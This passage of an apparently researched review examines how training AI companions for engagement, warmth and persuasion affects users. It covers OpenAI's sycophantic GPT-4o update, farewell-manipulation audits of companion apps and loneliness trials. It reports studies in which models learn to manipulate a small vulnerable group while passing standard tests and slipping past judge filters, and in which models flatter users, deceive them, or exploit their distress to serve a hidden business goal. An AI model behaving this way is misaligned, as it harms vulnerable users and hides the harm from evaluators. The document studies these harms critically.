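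An invented example shows why training leads a model to treat the two groups differently. Suppose the 98% approve of good advice 80% of the time and of harmful encouragement 10% of the time, while the 2% approve of good advice 30% of the time and of harmful encouragement 90% of the time. A model that always gives good advice then gets approval in 79.0% of chats, and one that always gives harmful encouragement gets it in 11.6%. A model that gives good advice to the 98% and harmful encouragement to the 2% gets it in 80.2%. The gain is small, but training keeps pushing the model towards it as long as the model can recognise the 2%.

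Such a model is hard to detect. A test with 50 randomly chosen users would have a 36% chance of including none of the 2%. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between this model and the original.

Williams and colleagues tried two kinds of remedy. One was to mix ordinary safety examples into the training data, up to three-quarters of the total. In the therapy setting this did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, but it improved the model's scores on the standard tests, so a developer might have concluded that the problem was solved.

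They also used a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, as a judge to remove harmful conversations before training. They tried several versions of the judge, and none worked reliably. In the therapy and political settings, the judge recognised most harmful replies, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from borderline cases that got through. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from lying about failed bookings, but the model then learned to talk people out of booking, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination. The judge often missed this.

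Meta's later experiments support part of this account by showing that real feedback also contained patterns that training could exploit, though the resulting habits were more silly than harmful. The rise in the assistant's farewells was easy to notice because it showed up in the overall figures. If the same rise had affected only 2% of users, the overall rate of "bye" would have increased by about 0.04 percentage points instead of 2.1, and Meta might well have overlooked it.

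The simulated conversations lasted only one or two turns. When Williams and colleagues trained over as many as ten steps, training became unstable and the model was not noticeably more harmful than after the shorter training. Their work shows that a model can learn whom to manipulate, but not that it can learn to build dependency over months. They expect better training methods to make long-term manipulation more effective, which is plausible, but they have not tested this.

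### Training for warmth

Warmth is an obvious trait for a companion company to train for. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) tested whether training for warmth affects what a model says as well as how it says it.

Researchers took 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite its replies to sound warmer while keeping the same content. They then fine-tuned five models, ranging from Llama-8b to GPT-4o, on the rewritten replies. Fine-tuning means further training a finished model on a small set of examples. All five models then answered questions about general knowledge, medicine, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

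On plain questions the original models were wrong between 4% and 35% of the time, depending on the task. Warmth training raised the error rate by 7.4 percentage points on average, with the largest increase, 8.6 points, on medical questions. The gap between the warm and original models then depended on what else the user said:

| What the user added to the question | Extra errors by the warm models, in percentage points |
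|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| An expression of sadness | 11.9 |
| A mistaken belief about the answer | 11.0 |
| A mistaken belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points. The average for plain questions is below that range, and the other three averages are near the bottom of it. Telling the model that the user felt close to it made no significant difference, although companion companies try to create that closeness. Sadness made the biggest difference of any single addition, and people often turn to companions when they are sad.

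Ibrahim and colleagues found that the training had not made the models worse in general. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest one lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. The warm models also refused harmful requests about as often. Their replies were shorter, but the average effect fell only to 7.0 points after adjusting for length.

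The most useful control was a set of "cold" models, which the researchers fine-tuned on the same conversations after rewriting the replies to be blunt and neutral. The cold models performed between 3 points worse and 13 points better than the originals, so fine-tuning alone can't explain the warm models' mistakes. Some of the warm rewrites may have changed the content, since the researchers checked a sample of only 50. When they told the models to be warm instead of training them, the effect was similar but smaller and less consistent.

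The experiment doesn't show that a warm chatbot has to be less accurate. Good therapists are both warm and accurate, and Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training chatbots on examples of people who disagree kindly. The experiment also used questions with clear answers, whereas companion users more often want to talk about a quarrel or a bad week.

*Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (Li, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested seven existing models on 200 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Each model judged every post twice, once as a story about a stranger and once as a message from the user. When a model had criticised the stranger, it withheld the criticism from the user between 28% of the time (Claude Sonnet 4.5) and 46% of the time (Llama 3.3). Most models withheld more when given the user's emotional state, and loneliness and distress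 had the largest effects.

Part of the basic gap may come from a difference in the prompts. Li and colleagues asked for a comment on the stranger's actions but gave the user's version without any instruction, and a model may criticise less when it isn't asked to judge. That would not explain why loneliness increased the effect. The models often avoided giving a verdict rather than saying the user was right. This is a milder fault than agreeing with a falsehood, but it still leaves a lonely person without an honest opinion.

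### Training for persuasion

A company that sells through a chatbot has a reason to make the chatbot persuasive. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. Each model wrote two messages about the same product, candidate or news story, 20 simulated people chose between them, and the model trained on the winning message. In a variant, the models also learned to predict the audience's comments. The models were instructed to stay truthful.

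El and Zou checked each model for five kinds of bad behaviour, such as misdescribing a product, and found an increase in nine of the ten combinations of model and behaviour. Some of the relative increases sound alarming because the behaviour was rare to begin with. For example, the share of Qwen's social media posts that contained disinformation rose by 189%, from 1.7% to 4.8%.

Training often made the models more deceptive, but deception and success did not always rise together. Llama's posts became more popular while the share containing disinformation fell from 7.8% to 5.5%. Qwen misdescribed products more often after training but won almost no extra customers.

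The researchers also tested the trained Llama's sales pitches on people. In 925 comparisons, participants said the trained model's pitch would make them more likely to buy 56% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. The gain is modest, but it came from a short round of training on a small model, and it shows that training with simulated customers can improve a model's pitches to real ones.

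Researchers have found larger effects on people in studies where they told a model to pursue a goal. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews several. In one, Sabour and colleagues gave GPT-4o advisers a hidden aim, and the odds that participants chose the worse option rose five- to eightfold. If 20% would otherwise have chosen it, 56% to 67% would do so with these advisers. Participants still rated the advisers as helpful, so customer satisfaction scores would not have revealed the problem.

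The evidence on personalisation is mixed. In debates, GPT-4 was about as persuasive as people, and more persuasive when it had personal information about its opponent. But political messages tailored to their readers were only slightly more persuasive than generic ones. Neither kind of study resembles a year of conversations with a companion. An experiment with 10,101 participants, which Jiang and colleagues also cite, found that how often a model tries to manipulate people does not reliably predict how often it succeeds. Testing only for attempts could therefore give a poor estimate of the harm.

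Jiang and colleagues tested whether models exploit a customer's weakness when a business gives the models a hidden goal. They first recorded which of two options each model recommended without a goal, then told it to promote the other one. For example, a model that had recommended a $420 refund to an airline customer short of money switched to a $150 voucher, and gave the customer's tight finances as the reason.

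Of the 15 models, 14 followed such goals, and 12 used the customer's distress or lack of money to do so. In the nine open models, mentioning distress rather than calm raised the rate of exploitation by 6.7 percentage points, and mentioning money trouble rather than plenty of money raised it by 10.4 points. Having nobody to talk to, the tested situation closest to loneliness, made no difference.

The exception was GPT-6.1-sol, one of the newest models tested, which promoted the hidden goal in at most 2.1% of replies. Three Gemini models did so in 86% to 91% of replies when the goal was explicit. More capable models therefore don't necessarily exploit people for a company, and a developer's choices probably matter a great deal. General-purpose LLM judges averaged at most 62% accuracy at spotting exploitation from the conversation, where guessing would score 50%. Detectors that the researchers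 trained for the task reached 79%. Williams and colleagues' filters might have worked better with a specialised judge, although the detectors were less accurate on weaknesses that were not in their training data.

### From experiments to products

These experiments give good evidence that a training objective can cause harmful behaviour. In most settings, Williams and colleagues' model rarely behaved badly before training. In Ibrahim and colleagues' study, the comparison with the cold models shows that the style of the training data caused the harmful behaviour.

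The experiments show much less about particular companies. Chai and Meta have published details showing that Chai selected replies for engagement and Meta trained for it. Those publications don't cover how Replika or Character.AI trained their models, and Meta's account of its characters covers versions released up to April 2025, well before its Muse agent.

Chai and Meta tested real users but measured only benefits to the product, while Williams and colleagues measured harm in simulated users, so these experiments don't show whether optimising for engagement harms real people. Real people may be harder to manipulate than a language model told to play someone gullible, or they may reward harmful replies in ways the researchers did not simulate. Williams and colleagues point out that repeatedly releasing a possibly manipulative model to real people would be expensive and could be unethical.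 Companies that already run A/B tests could learn a good deal without such releases by asking users in each group, some months later, how they are sleeping and how often they see their friends.

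## What companies measured and released, and audits of their products

Companies rarely publish the tests they use to decide which version of a chatbot to release. The best-documented case is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI released in April 2025 and withdrew within days. OpenAI has explained it twice, and journalists have since interviewed many of the people involved. The case resembles the invented choice between update A and update B, except that some OpenAI staff had doubts before the release.

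### The April 2025 update

The fullest account is *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation drawing on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. In early 2023, OpenAI hired an audience measurement company to track how often people used ChatGPT. Nick Turley, who now runs the product, recalled that the move was controversial because some colleagues didn't see why usage mattered. By April 2025, the rate at which people returned each day or week had become an important measure of success.

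For the April update, engineers built many versions of GPT-4o, each trained slightly differently. They picked the few that scored best on tests of intelligence and safety, then A/B tested them on some of ChatGPT's users. A version that staff called HH won. Four employees said users preferred its replies and were more likely to return to it daily.

OpenAI then gave HH to Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, which checks new versions by talking to them. A member of the team told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that HH had seemed off because it flattered users extravagantly and did too much to prolong the conversation. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the problem. OpenAI released HH anyway, and by Friday 25 April it had reached all users.

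Users began complaining almost at once. One asked, as a joke, whether a café serving soggy cereal was a good business idea, and got the reply that it had potential. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed ChatGPT's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

That version, called GG, dated from late March and was also sycophantic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged this when he complained publicly about "the last couple of" updates. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI did not return to an earlier version because it wanted to keep GG's improvements in maths, science and coding. Altman had already received emails in March from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had.

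Public pressure therefore worked within a weekend against flattery that users found ridiculous, but a milder form remained. That form may have been more dangerous for some people because they were less likely to notice it. The Times found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT, but this count doesn't show how many of the crises were caused by the flattery.

### How OpenAI explained it

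In a short first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. It promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction instead.

A few days later, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reported that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested alone. One of them added a reward for replies that users had marked with a thumbs-up. The company believed that, together, the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Meta had a similar problem when it trained on heart emojis.

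OpenAI also had no test for sycophancy in its release process, although sycophancy was against its guidelines for the model and Anthropic had built such a test in 2022. Some OpenAI researchers were studying emotional reliance, but their work did not yet affect releases. The safety tests that could block a release mostly checked for direct harm by malicious users, so a chatbot that flattered ordinary users would pass them.

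OpenAI's account and the Times investigation disagree about how clear the warning was. OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, though some testers felt the model was "slightly" off. The employees who described the Slack channel remember a discussion of sycophancy itself. Both could be true if that discussion never entered the formal review. Neither account disputes that OpenAI followed good A/B results despite its experts' unease. The company now says this was the wrong call.

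The episode shows a harmful trait getting through both stages the theory describes. Training on approval strengthened the flattery, and the A/B test then favoured the version that had it. The episode doesn't show that flattery brought people back, because HH also came with changes to memory and more recent information, which users may have liked for good reasons. OpenAI's explanations also give no figures for HH's lead over the other versions.

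OpenAI relied on user preferences before HH. In *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, a Wall Street Journal report, Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) describe how the company shifted towards training on users' one-click feedback and relied less on professionals' judgements. The blogger ziyunli quotes further passages of the report. ChatGPT showed users pairs of replies millions of times a day and asked which they preferred, and OpenAI trained GPT-4o on the answers. Early versions trained heavily this way did not improve much at science or reasoning. Some staff warned that relying too much on these signals could make the model unsafe, but engineers kept using them because people liked the result.

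Schechner and colleagues report that this feedback also significantly raised the number of daily users shown on OpenAI's internal dashboards. This is more direct evidence of a commercial reward than anything published about HH, although it comes from a newspaper's sources rather than the data itself.

### Code Orange and the 5% goal

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as the default with GPT-5, which flattered users less and challenged delusional ideas more. In October, Turley declared a "Code Orange", according to four employees with access to the company's Slack who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. He warned of unprecedented competition and said that the new, safer chatbot was not connecting with users. His announcement linked to a memo whose goals included raising the number of daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

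OpenAI's spokesperson, Hannah Wong, told the Times that return visits are a sign of usefulness, an argument the company had made before. The company calls its aim "healthy engagement".

OpenAI's goal of increasing daily users by 5% doesn't show how it planned to do so. It could have attracted new people or made ChatGPT faster, and neither would make anyone more dependent. The Times also names only one of the memo's goals, so readers can't tell how important growth was compared with the others. The accompanying complaint about connection makes the memo more worrying because it treats the safer personality as a commercial problem. In the same month, Altman said that OpenAI had mitigated the serious mental health issues and could let ChatGPT act more like a friend again. Users could then choose a personality such as "friendly" or "quirky".

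In December, Altman declared a "code red" and asked staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals", Schechner and colleagues report. Within eight months of withdrawing HH, OpenAI was planning to rely more on the kind of data it had blamed for HH's flattery. Altman reportedly believed the company had dealt with the worst effects. The term "code red" is less alarming than it sounds, because OpenAI uses such declarations to make staff focus on one thing, according to Mark Chen, its chief research officer, in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive Says* (2025).

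Commercial pressure lay behind these memos. OpenAI missed its target of a billion weekly users by the end of 2025 and was still struggling with subscribers who cancelled, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026).

After a study with MIT found that the heaviest users had the worst social and emotional outcomes on average, OpenAI's safety researchers suggested prompting people to take breaks during very long sessions. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the researchers were unsure how hard to push the product team, and that some colleagues thought the study was too small and poorly designed. OpenAI set the idea aside for months and added the reminders only after reports of severe harm. Doubts about the study may have been reasonable, but break reminders are easy to add and remove.

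Almost all of this evidence concerns OpenAI, and much of it comes from people who chose to talk to reporters. Some spoke with the company's approval and others anonymously, and both groups had reasons to be selective. Other companies may have made similar decisions that no one has described, or may have rejected a version like HH and had no reason to announce it.

### What OpenAI has changed since

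After withdrawing HH, OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's personality as grounds for stopping a release, even when the A/B results look good. It also began adding tests for sycophancy to its release process. Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at recognising mental health problems, but it still failed to notice harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. OpenAI told the Times that it had made its safeguards more reliable in long conversations. The MIT lab also found an improvement, though GPT-5 still responded poorly when users said they felt addicted to chatbots.

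In February 2026, OpenAI retired GPT-4o altogether. It had tried to do so in August 2025, but restored the model for paying subscribers after users protested. OpenAI officially attributed the second attempt to falling use, and Fortune (2026) reports that only 0.1% of ChatGPT's users still chose GPT-4o each day. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much* relays a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI officials had also found the model's harmful effects hard to contain. The company had credited GPT-4o with large jumps in daily users. OpenAI was therefore willing to give up a model that people returned to, although by then few used it and the company faced lawsuits over it.

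A later model, GPT-5.2, had safeguards that discouraged the kind of relationship people had formed with GPT-4o. GPT-5.5 Instant, which became the default in May 2026, asks fewer unnecessary follow-up questions when people want casual advice, according to Axios, whereas HH tended to keep conversations going. But the same release also made ChatGPT more personalised.

OpenAI has said much less about how it now chooses between versions. It publishes its total numbers of users and subscribers, but those totals can't show whether a new version wins by helping people or by making it harder for them to stop using it. In June 2026, 42 state attorneys general subpoenaed its records on sycophancy, user retention and advertising, according to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026). Those records might contain the missing figures, such as how far HH led the other versions and how much of that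 lead came from the heaviest users.

### What Replika knew about its heaviest users

Public Citizen cites a Harvard case study of how Replika tried to make money. The company's internal research found that heavy users were often struggling with problems such as bipolar disorder, emotional trauma, divorce or the loss of a job. Executives and investors considered turning Replika into a mental health app but decided against it. The founder, Eugenia Kuyda, pointed to the health and publicity risks of serving people in crisis.

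But those people were already using the app, and Replika later charged for erotic messages. Steven Adler, who worked on safety at OpenAI, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that upset users wrote on forums that they needed their companions to manage depression and suicidal thoughts. Replika was then running on OpenAI's technology, and OpenAI's staff argued over whether to allow this. Some thought it too risky, while others said adults should be free to choose. The companies eventually stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI banned developers from using its models for adult content. In October 2025 it announced that adults would be able to have erotic conversations with ChatGPT.

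Given its internal research, Replika could not assume that heavy users were satisfied and healthy. The research doesn't show that Replika made its users ill, since people who are already struggling may be more likely to seek out a companion. It also doesn't show that the company set out to profit from them.

### How companion apps respond to a goodbye

Outsiders can't see a company's A/B tests, but they can audit its product by talking to it. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) tested what companions do when a user tries to leave. They first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. In three collections of conversations, people did so in 11.5% to 23.2% of chats, and the rate was over 50% among some of the longest chats. An app could therefore often tell when an engaged user was about to leave.

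The researchers then tested six apps. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion, then sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". The researchers recorded the companion's next reply. They did this 200 times per app, using a new account or conversation each time. Two researchers judged every reply and agreed almost perfectly.

| App | Manipulative replies, out of 200 | Share |
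|---|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 118 | 59% |
| Talkie | 114 | 57% |
| Replika | 62 | 31% |
| Character.AI | 53 | 26.5% |
| Chai | 27 | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0 | 0% |

The paper's headline figure of 37% is the average for the first five apps. With Flourish included, it would be 31%.

The most common of these replies suggested that the user was leaving too soon, which a human friend might also say. In others, the companion said it would suffer if the user left, pressed for an answer, hinted at something the user would miss, or ignored the farewell. Some replies described the companion holding the user back, for example by grabbing their arm. The replies that claimed suffering or described restraint are the hardest to defend, and they made up at most 13% of all replies from the five apps.

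Flourish is a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose. None of its 200 replies to goodbyes was manipulative, so the true rate is probably below 1.5%. This shows that a chatbot can offer emotional support without trying to stop users from leaving. But Flourish sold no premium features when the researchers tested it and, unlike PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai, carried no advertising, so the result doesn't show that an app under ordinary commercial pressure would behave as well.

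Chai carried advertising, sold premium features and had published its method for selecting engaging replies, yet its rate was less than a quarter of PolyBuzz's. The researchers reached Chai through a developer API, which may have behaved differently from the app. Even so, the gap suggests that commercial apps have considerable choice about how their companions say goodbye.

The audit can't establish why the companions behaved this way. The cause could be the company's training or instructions or, as with jealousy, the fiction that models learn from. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers talked to a variety of popular characters, and some may have been designed to be clingy. De Freitas and colleagues leave open both the cause and whether the designers knew about the behaviour.

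### What the farewells did to people

The researchers tested whether such replies keep people talking by having 1,161 American adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie. Each participant then sent a farewell and received either a neutral goodbye or one of five manipulative replies taken from the audit. They could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of these exchanges, set in an imaginary app, and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

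| Reply to the farewell | Average time stayed | Messages sent | Intention to quit, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hint of something to miss | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Restraint | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Pressure to answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
| Claim that the companion needs the user | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

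All five manipulative replies kept people in the chat longer than the neutral one. The abstract's claim that they increased engagement by up to 14 times refers to the number of messages. The largest increase in time spent chatting was 82 seconds.

Curiosity explained much of the effect of the hint, in which Jessie said there was one more thing to say. Anger explained some of the extra messages after each of the five replies but did not make people stay longer, probably because they wrote a quick complaint and left. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that continued. In three-quarters of them, the participant repeated that they wanted to leave, and 43% of participants were polite about it. After Jessie tried to restrain one participant, they offered to talk again that evening.

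Another experiment with 1,160 people compared the hint with a neutral goodbye after five or 15 minutes of conversation. The hint worked equally well in both cases. It raised curiosity but did not change enjoyment, so this tactic doesn't need an established bond. It is still unknown whether guilt works better on someone who has used a companion for a year.

The comparison is weak because the neutral reply closed the conversation, while most of the others gave people something to answer. The researchers did not test an ordinary question, such as one about plans for the evening, which might also have kept people for another minute. The experiments therefore show that a companion can delay people who are trying to leave, but not how much of the delay comes from manipulation.

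The results are also some evidence against the idea that companies have carefully tuned these farewells. The hint kept people longest and did not make them more likely to say they would quit, yet it made up only about 16% of the manipulative replies in the audit. The most common reply, that the user was leaving too soon, was among the least effective. A company that had tested which farewells kept users longest would probably have used the hint much more.

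The behaviour could therefore get worse without anyone intending harm. People who read the exchanges disliked restraint and neediness, so a company that tracked its cancellations might remove both, but it would have little reason to remove the hint. None of the experiments measured whether people came back the next day, so they don't show whether a few extra minutes at each goodbye would grow into a habit or just become annoying.

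## Randomised trials of companion-like AI on people

The farewell experiments followed people for minutes, so they can't show whether a companion becomes a habit or does lasting good. Several research teams have run trials lasting one to five weeks. They randomly assign people to use a companion, another kind of chatbot or something else, such as word games. Random assignment lets the researchers attribute later differences between the groups to what each group used.

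People feel less lonely straight after talking to a companion, but trials over several weeks have mostly found no lasting change in loneliness. In the largest of these trials, chatbots that encouraged users to bond with them made people more attached but did not measurably improve their mental or social health.

### Relief straight after a conversation

*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence of a benefit. In one experiment, participants spent 15 minutes talking to an AI companion, talking to another participant, using YouTube or doing nothing. They rated their loneliness on a 100-point scale before and after.

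| Activity | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI companion | 33.5 | 26.8 | −6.8 |
| Another person | 38.4 | 31.3 | −7.1 |
| YouTube | 31.9 | 28.8 | −3.1 |
| Nothing | 41.2 | 46.1 | +4.9 |

The companion helped about as much as the person did, but the person was a stranger doing paid online tasks, not a friend. The fall after YouTube was not statistically significant. Each group had only 37 to 58 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference between the companion and the stranger. The researchers also excluded about half of their recruits, mostly for failing a confusing comprehension question, but the results held when they included them.

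A larger experiment with 1,381 people tested what makes a companion comforting. It used three chatbots that all ran on GPT-4 but had different instructions. Loneliness fell by 8.7 points after a chat with the caring companion and by 2.1 points after a chat with a formal, unemotional assistant. Loneliness did not change significantly with a chatbot that could only do sums, convert units and correct grammar. Participants felt far more heard by the companion than by the assistant (71 points against 25), and this accounted for most of the difference in loneliness. Ordinary assistants such as ChatGPT are much warmer than the one in this experiment, so a companion's advantage over them is probably smaller.

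People who rate their loneliness just before and just after a chat may guess what the researchers hope to find. De Freitas and colleagues therefore ran another experiment in which participants rated their loneliness only afterwards, and again found that those who chatted with the companion reported less loneliness. This makes guessing a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out.

### Whether the relief adds up

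The same team also ran a week-long trial. One group talked to a companion for 15 minutes a day and rated their loneliness before and after each chat. The control group did not use the companion and rated their loneliness once a day. Of those who completed the week, 314 were in the companion group and 362 were in the control group.

Loneliness fell after the companion chat every day, from a weekly average of 36.6 points before the chat to 30.7 after it. The after-chat scores were about 5 points lower than the control group's, and the difference was significant on four of the seven days. More people dropped out of the companion group (23% against 14%), but the results were similar when the dropouts were included.

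The published coefficients imply that loneliness before each chat fell by about 1.35 points a day, while the control group's loneliness fell by 1.42. Both groups improved at nearly the same rate, perhaps because people found the daily questions caring in themselves. If the relief from each chat had lasted until the next day, the companion group's scores would have fallen faster than the control group's. The trial is therefore good evidence that a companion relieves loneliness for a while each day, but it gives no sign that the benefit accumulates.

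A newer trial had similar results. UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports that Ruo-Ning Li and other researchers assigned 296 first-semester university students to one of three daily activities for two weeks. Some texted a randomly chosen fellow student, some chatted with a supportive AI friend and some wrote a one-sentence journal entry. Only the students who texted a person became less lonely, and the chatbot did no better than the journal. 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* puts the fall in loneliness at about 9%.

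Li had expected the chatbot to do as well as the stranger, as it had in the 15-minute experiment. One possible reason it didn't is that a fellow student can become a friend on campus. The psychologist Nicholas Epley suggested another reason in Fortune (2026), that talking to a chatbot doesn't give people the sense that another person knows them. Feeling heard for 15 minutes may not be enough to give them that sense.

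### Three weeks of Replika or word games

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned 183 adults to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika, a commercial companion, or playing word games such as Wordle. Participants sent timestamped screenshots as proof, and 155 completed the trial.

The two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or how they thought the activity affected their relationships. But with about 78 people per group, the trial had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was at least 0.45 standard deviations, which is fairly large. Detecting a difference of 0.2, the size of the drop that De Freitas and colleagues saw after each chat, would take about 400 people per group.

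Replika users reported a greater wish for company, support and someone to talk to after one and two weeks, but not after three. Guingrich and Graziano interpret this as a stronger desire to connect with other people. That would be good if it led users to call a friend, but people whose companion had left them wanting more could give the same answers.

The follow-up four weeks later is some of the best evidence against the idea that companions are generally addictive. Among those who replied, 14 of 65 people had kept using Replika after the three-week trial ended, and six were still using it. In the word-game group, 40 of 65 had kept playing, and 26 were still playing. Word games are a demanding comparison because a new puzzle each day encourages a daily habit, but most of the Replika group stopped using the app once nobody was paying them to continue.

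People who saw Replika as more humanlike said it had affected their social lives more, usually for the better. The researchers did not assign people to see it that way, and scores on the separate social health scale showed no such link. These participants may have been more enthusiastic about everything the chatbot did.

Guingrich and Graziano also review a five-week trial with 149 people by Chandra and colleagues (2025; a different team from the one that built the Bayesian model of sycophancy). Over the five weeks, people who used a general chatbot for social and emotional conversations grew more attached to it but not more dependent on it. They also grew fonder of spending time with other people.

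### Four weeks with different versions of ChatGPT

Fang, Liu and colleagues ran a larger trial, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025). It was the experimental half of the MIT research that led OpenAI's safety staff to suggest break reminders; the other half was an analysis of ChatGPT's usage logs. Four of the eleven researchers worked at OpenAI.

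The team asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. It randomly assigned each person a way of communicating with the chatbot (text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice) and a kind of conversation (personal, non-personal or about anything they liked), making nine groups of about 109 people. People assigned to personal or non-personal conversations received a new prompt each day to start them off. The team measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use of it.

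Neither the way people communicated with ChatGPT nor the kind of conversation had a significant effect on these outcomes. A company might add an engaging voice to keep people talking, so it is somewhat reassuring that four weeks of it made no clear difference. Participants became slightly less lonely over the month and also socialised slightly less, but every group used ChatGPT, so we can't tell from the trial whether using it caused either change.

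The result that attracted more attention was that participants who spent more time on ChatGPT were lonelier, socialised less and showed more dependence and problematic use. Usage time was not randomised. The researchers set a minimum of five minutes a day, and participants chose whether to exceed it.

Such a pattern can arise even if the chatbot has no effect. Suppose 200 of 1,000 participants are having a bad month, and half of them use the chatbot heavily because they want someone to talk to. Of the other 800, only a tenth use it heavily. Then 100 of the 180 heavy users (56%) are having a bad month, compared with 100 of the 820 lighter users (12%). Heavy users would look much worse off, although the bad month caused the heavy use. Adjusting for how lonely people were at the start would only partly solve this, because a bad month can begin after loneliness is first measured.

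The opposite is also possible, since long sessions could leave less time for friends, and both could be true of the same person. Guingrich and Graziano point out that the associations were small, with coefficients between 0.03 and −0.06. To find out whether heavy use causes harm, researchers would have to assign the amount of use at random, for example by limiting some people to ten minutes a day and asking others to use the companion for an hour.

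### Setting the dose of relationship-seeking

Kirk and colleagues varied how strongly a chatbot invited a bond, which they call relationship-seeking. This behaviour includes humour, claimed feelings, self-disclosure and signs of interest in the user. They controlled it by changing the model's internal workings rather than by giving it instructions, which a user can usually override by asking the chatbot to act more like a friend.

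A language model passes text through a series of layers, each of which represents the text as long lists of numbers called activations. A steering vector is another list of numbers, which researchers add to the activations at one layer:

steered activations = original activations + λ × steering vector

To find the vector, the team collected thousands of pairs of replies to the same message, one relationship-seeking and one relationship-avoiding. They then trained the vector so that adding it made relationship-seeking replies more likely and subtracting it made relationship-avoiding replies more likely. The multiplier λ sets the dose. The model behaves as usual at λ = 0, is strongly relationship-seeking at +1, and is cold and formal at −1.

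In a preliminary study, 297 people found that models steered at higher doses (λ) seemed more relationship-seeking and that their replies stayed coherent. The steered model largely kept its manner when simulated users asked it to change, unlike models that relied on instructions. However, sycophancy rose with the dose, from 37% at λ = −1.5 to 89% at λ = +1.5. The trials used a narrower range, from −1 to +1, but the more relationship-seeking models probably still agreed with people more, so some of the effects may come from flattery.

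### What Kirk and colleagues tested

The main trial enrolled 2,028 British adults, who talked to a steered version of Llama 3.1, an open model, for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers made three random assignments for each person:

- one of five doses: −1, −0.5, 0, +0.5 or +1
- emotional and personal topics, or debates about British policy
- a model that remembered earlier conversations, or one that did not

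Of those who had at least one conversation, 91% stayed to the final session, and dropout did not differ between the groups. A separate study tested whether one conversation is enough to produce a lasting effect. It gave 1,506 people a single session with the same three assignments and questioned them again about a month later. The researchers did not randomly assign people between the two studies, so comparisons between the studies are weaker evidence than comparisons within each one.

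Most of the main results compare the two positive doses with the two negative ones. People in the comparison group were therefore talking to a deliberately cold chatbot. Kirk and colleagues place the typical model released in 2025 at about +0.3 on their scale, so switching from an ordinary assistant to a companion would probably have a smaller effect than these:

| Outcome, on a 100-point scale | Relationship-seeking minus relationship-avoiding |
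|---|---|
| Engaging | +7.4 |
| Likeable | +5.4 |
| Helpful | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Feeling understood and connected | +10.3 |
| Sadness when the week's conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Reliance on the AI | +2.7 |
| Comfort with sharing personal thoughts | +2.5 |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Seeing the AI as a friend more than a tool | +14.5 |

In the first session, people rated relationship-seeking models 11 points more engaging than relationship-avoiding ones, but by the twentieth session the gap was only 4 points. Slightly more than half of the narrowing came from higher ratings of the relationship-avoiding models, which rose by 0.19 points per session. The rest came from lower ratings of the relationship-seeking models, which fell by 0.17 points per session. A company that chose between the two after one conversation would overestimate how much its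 users would prefer the relationship-seeking model a month later.

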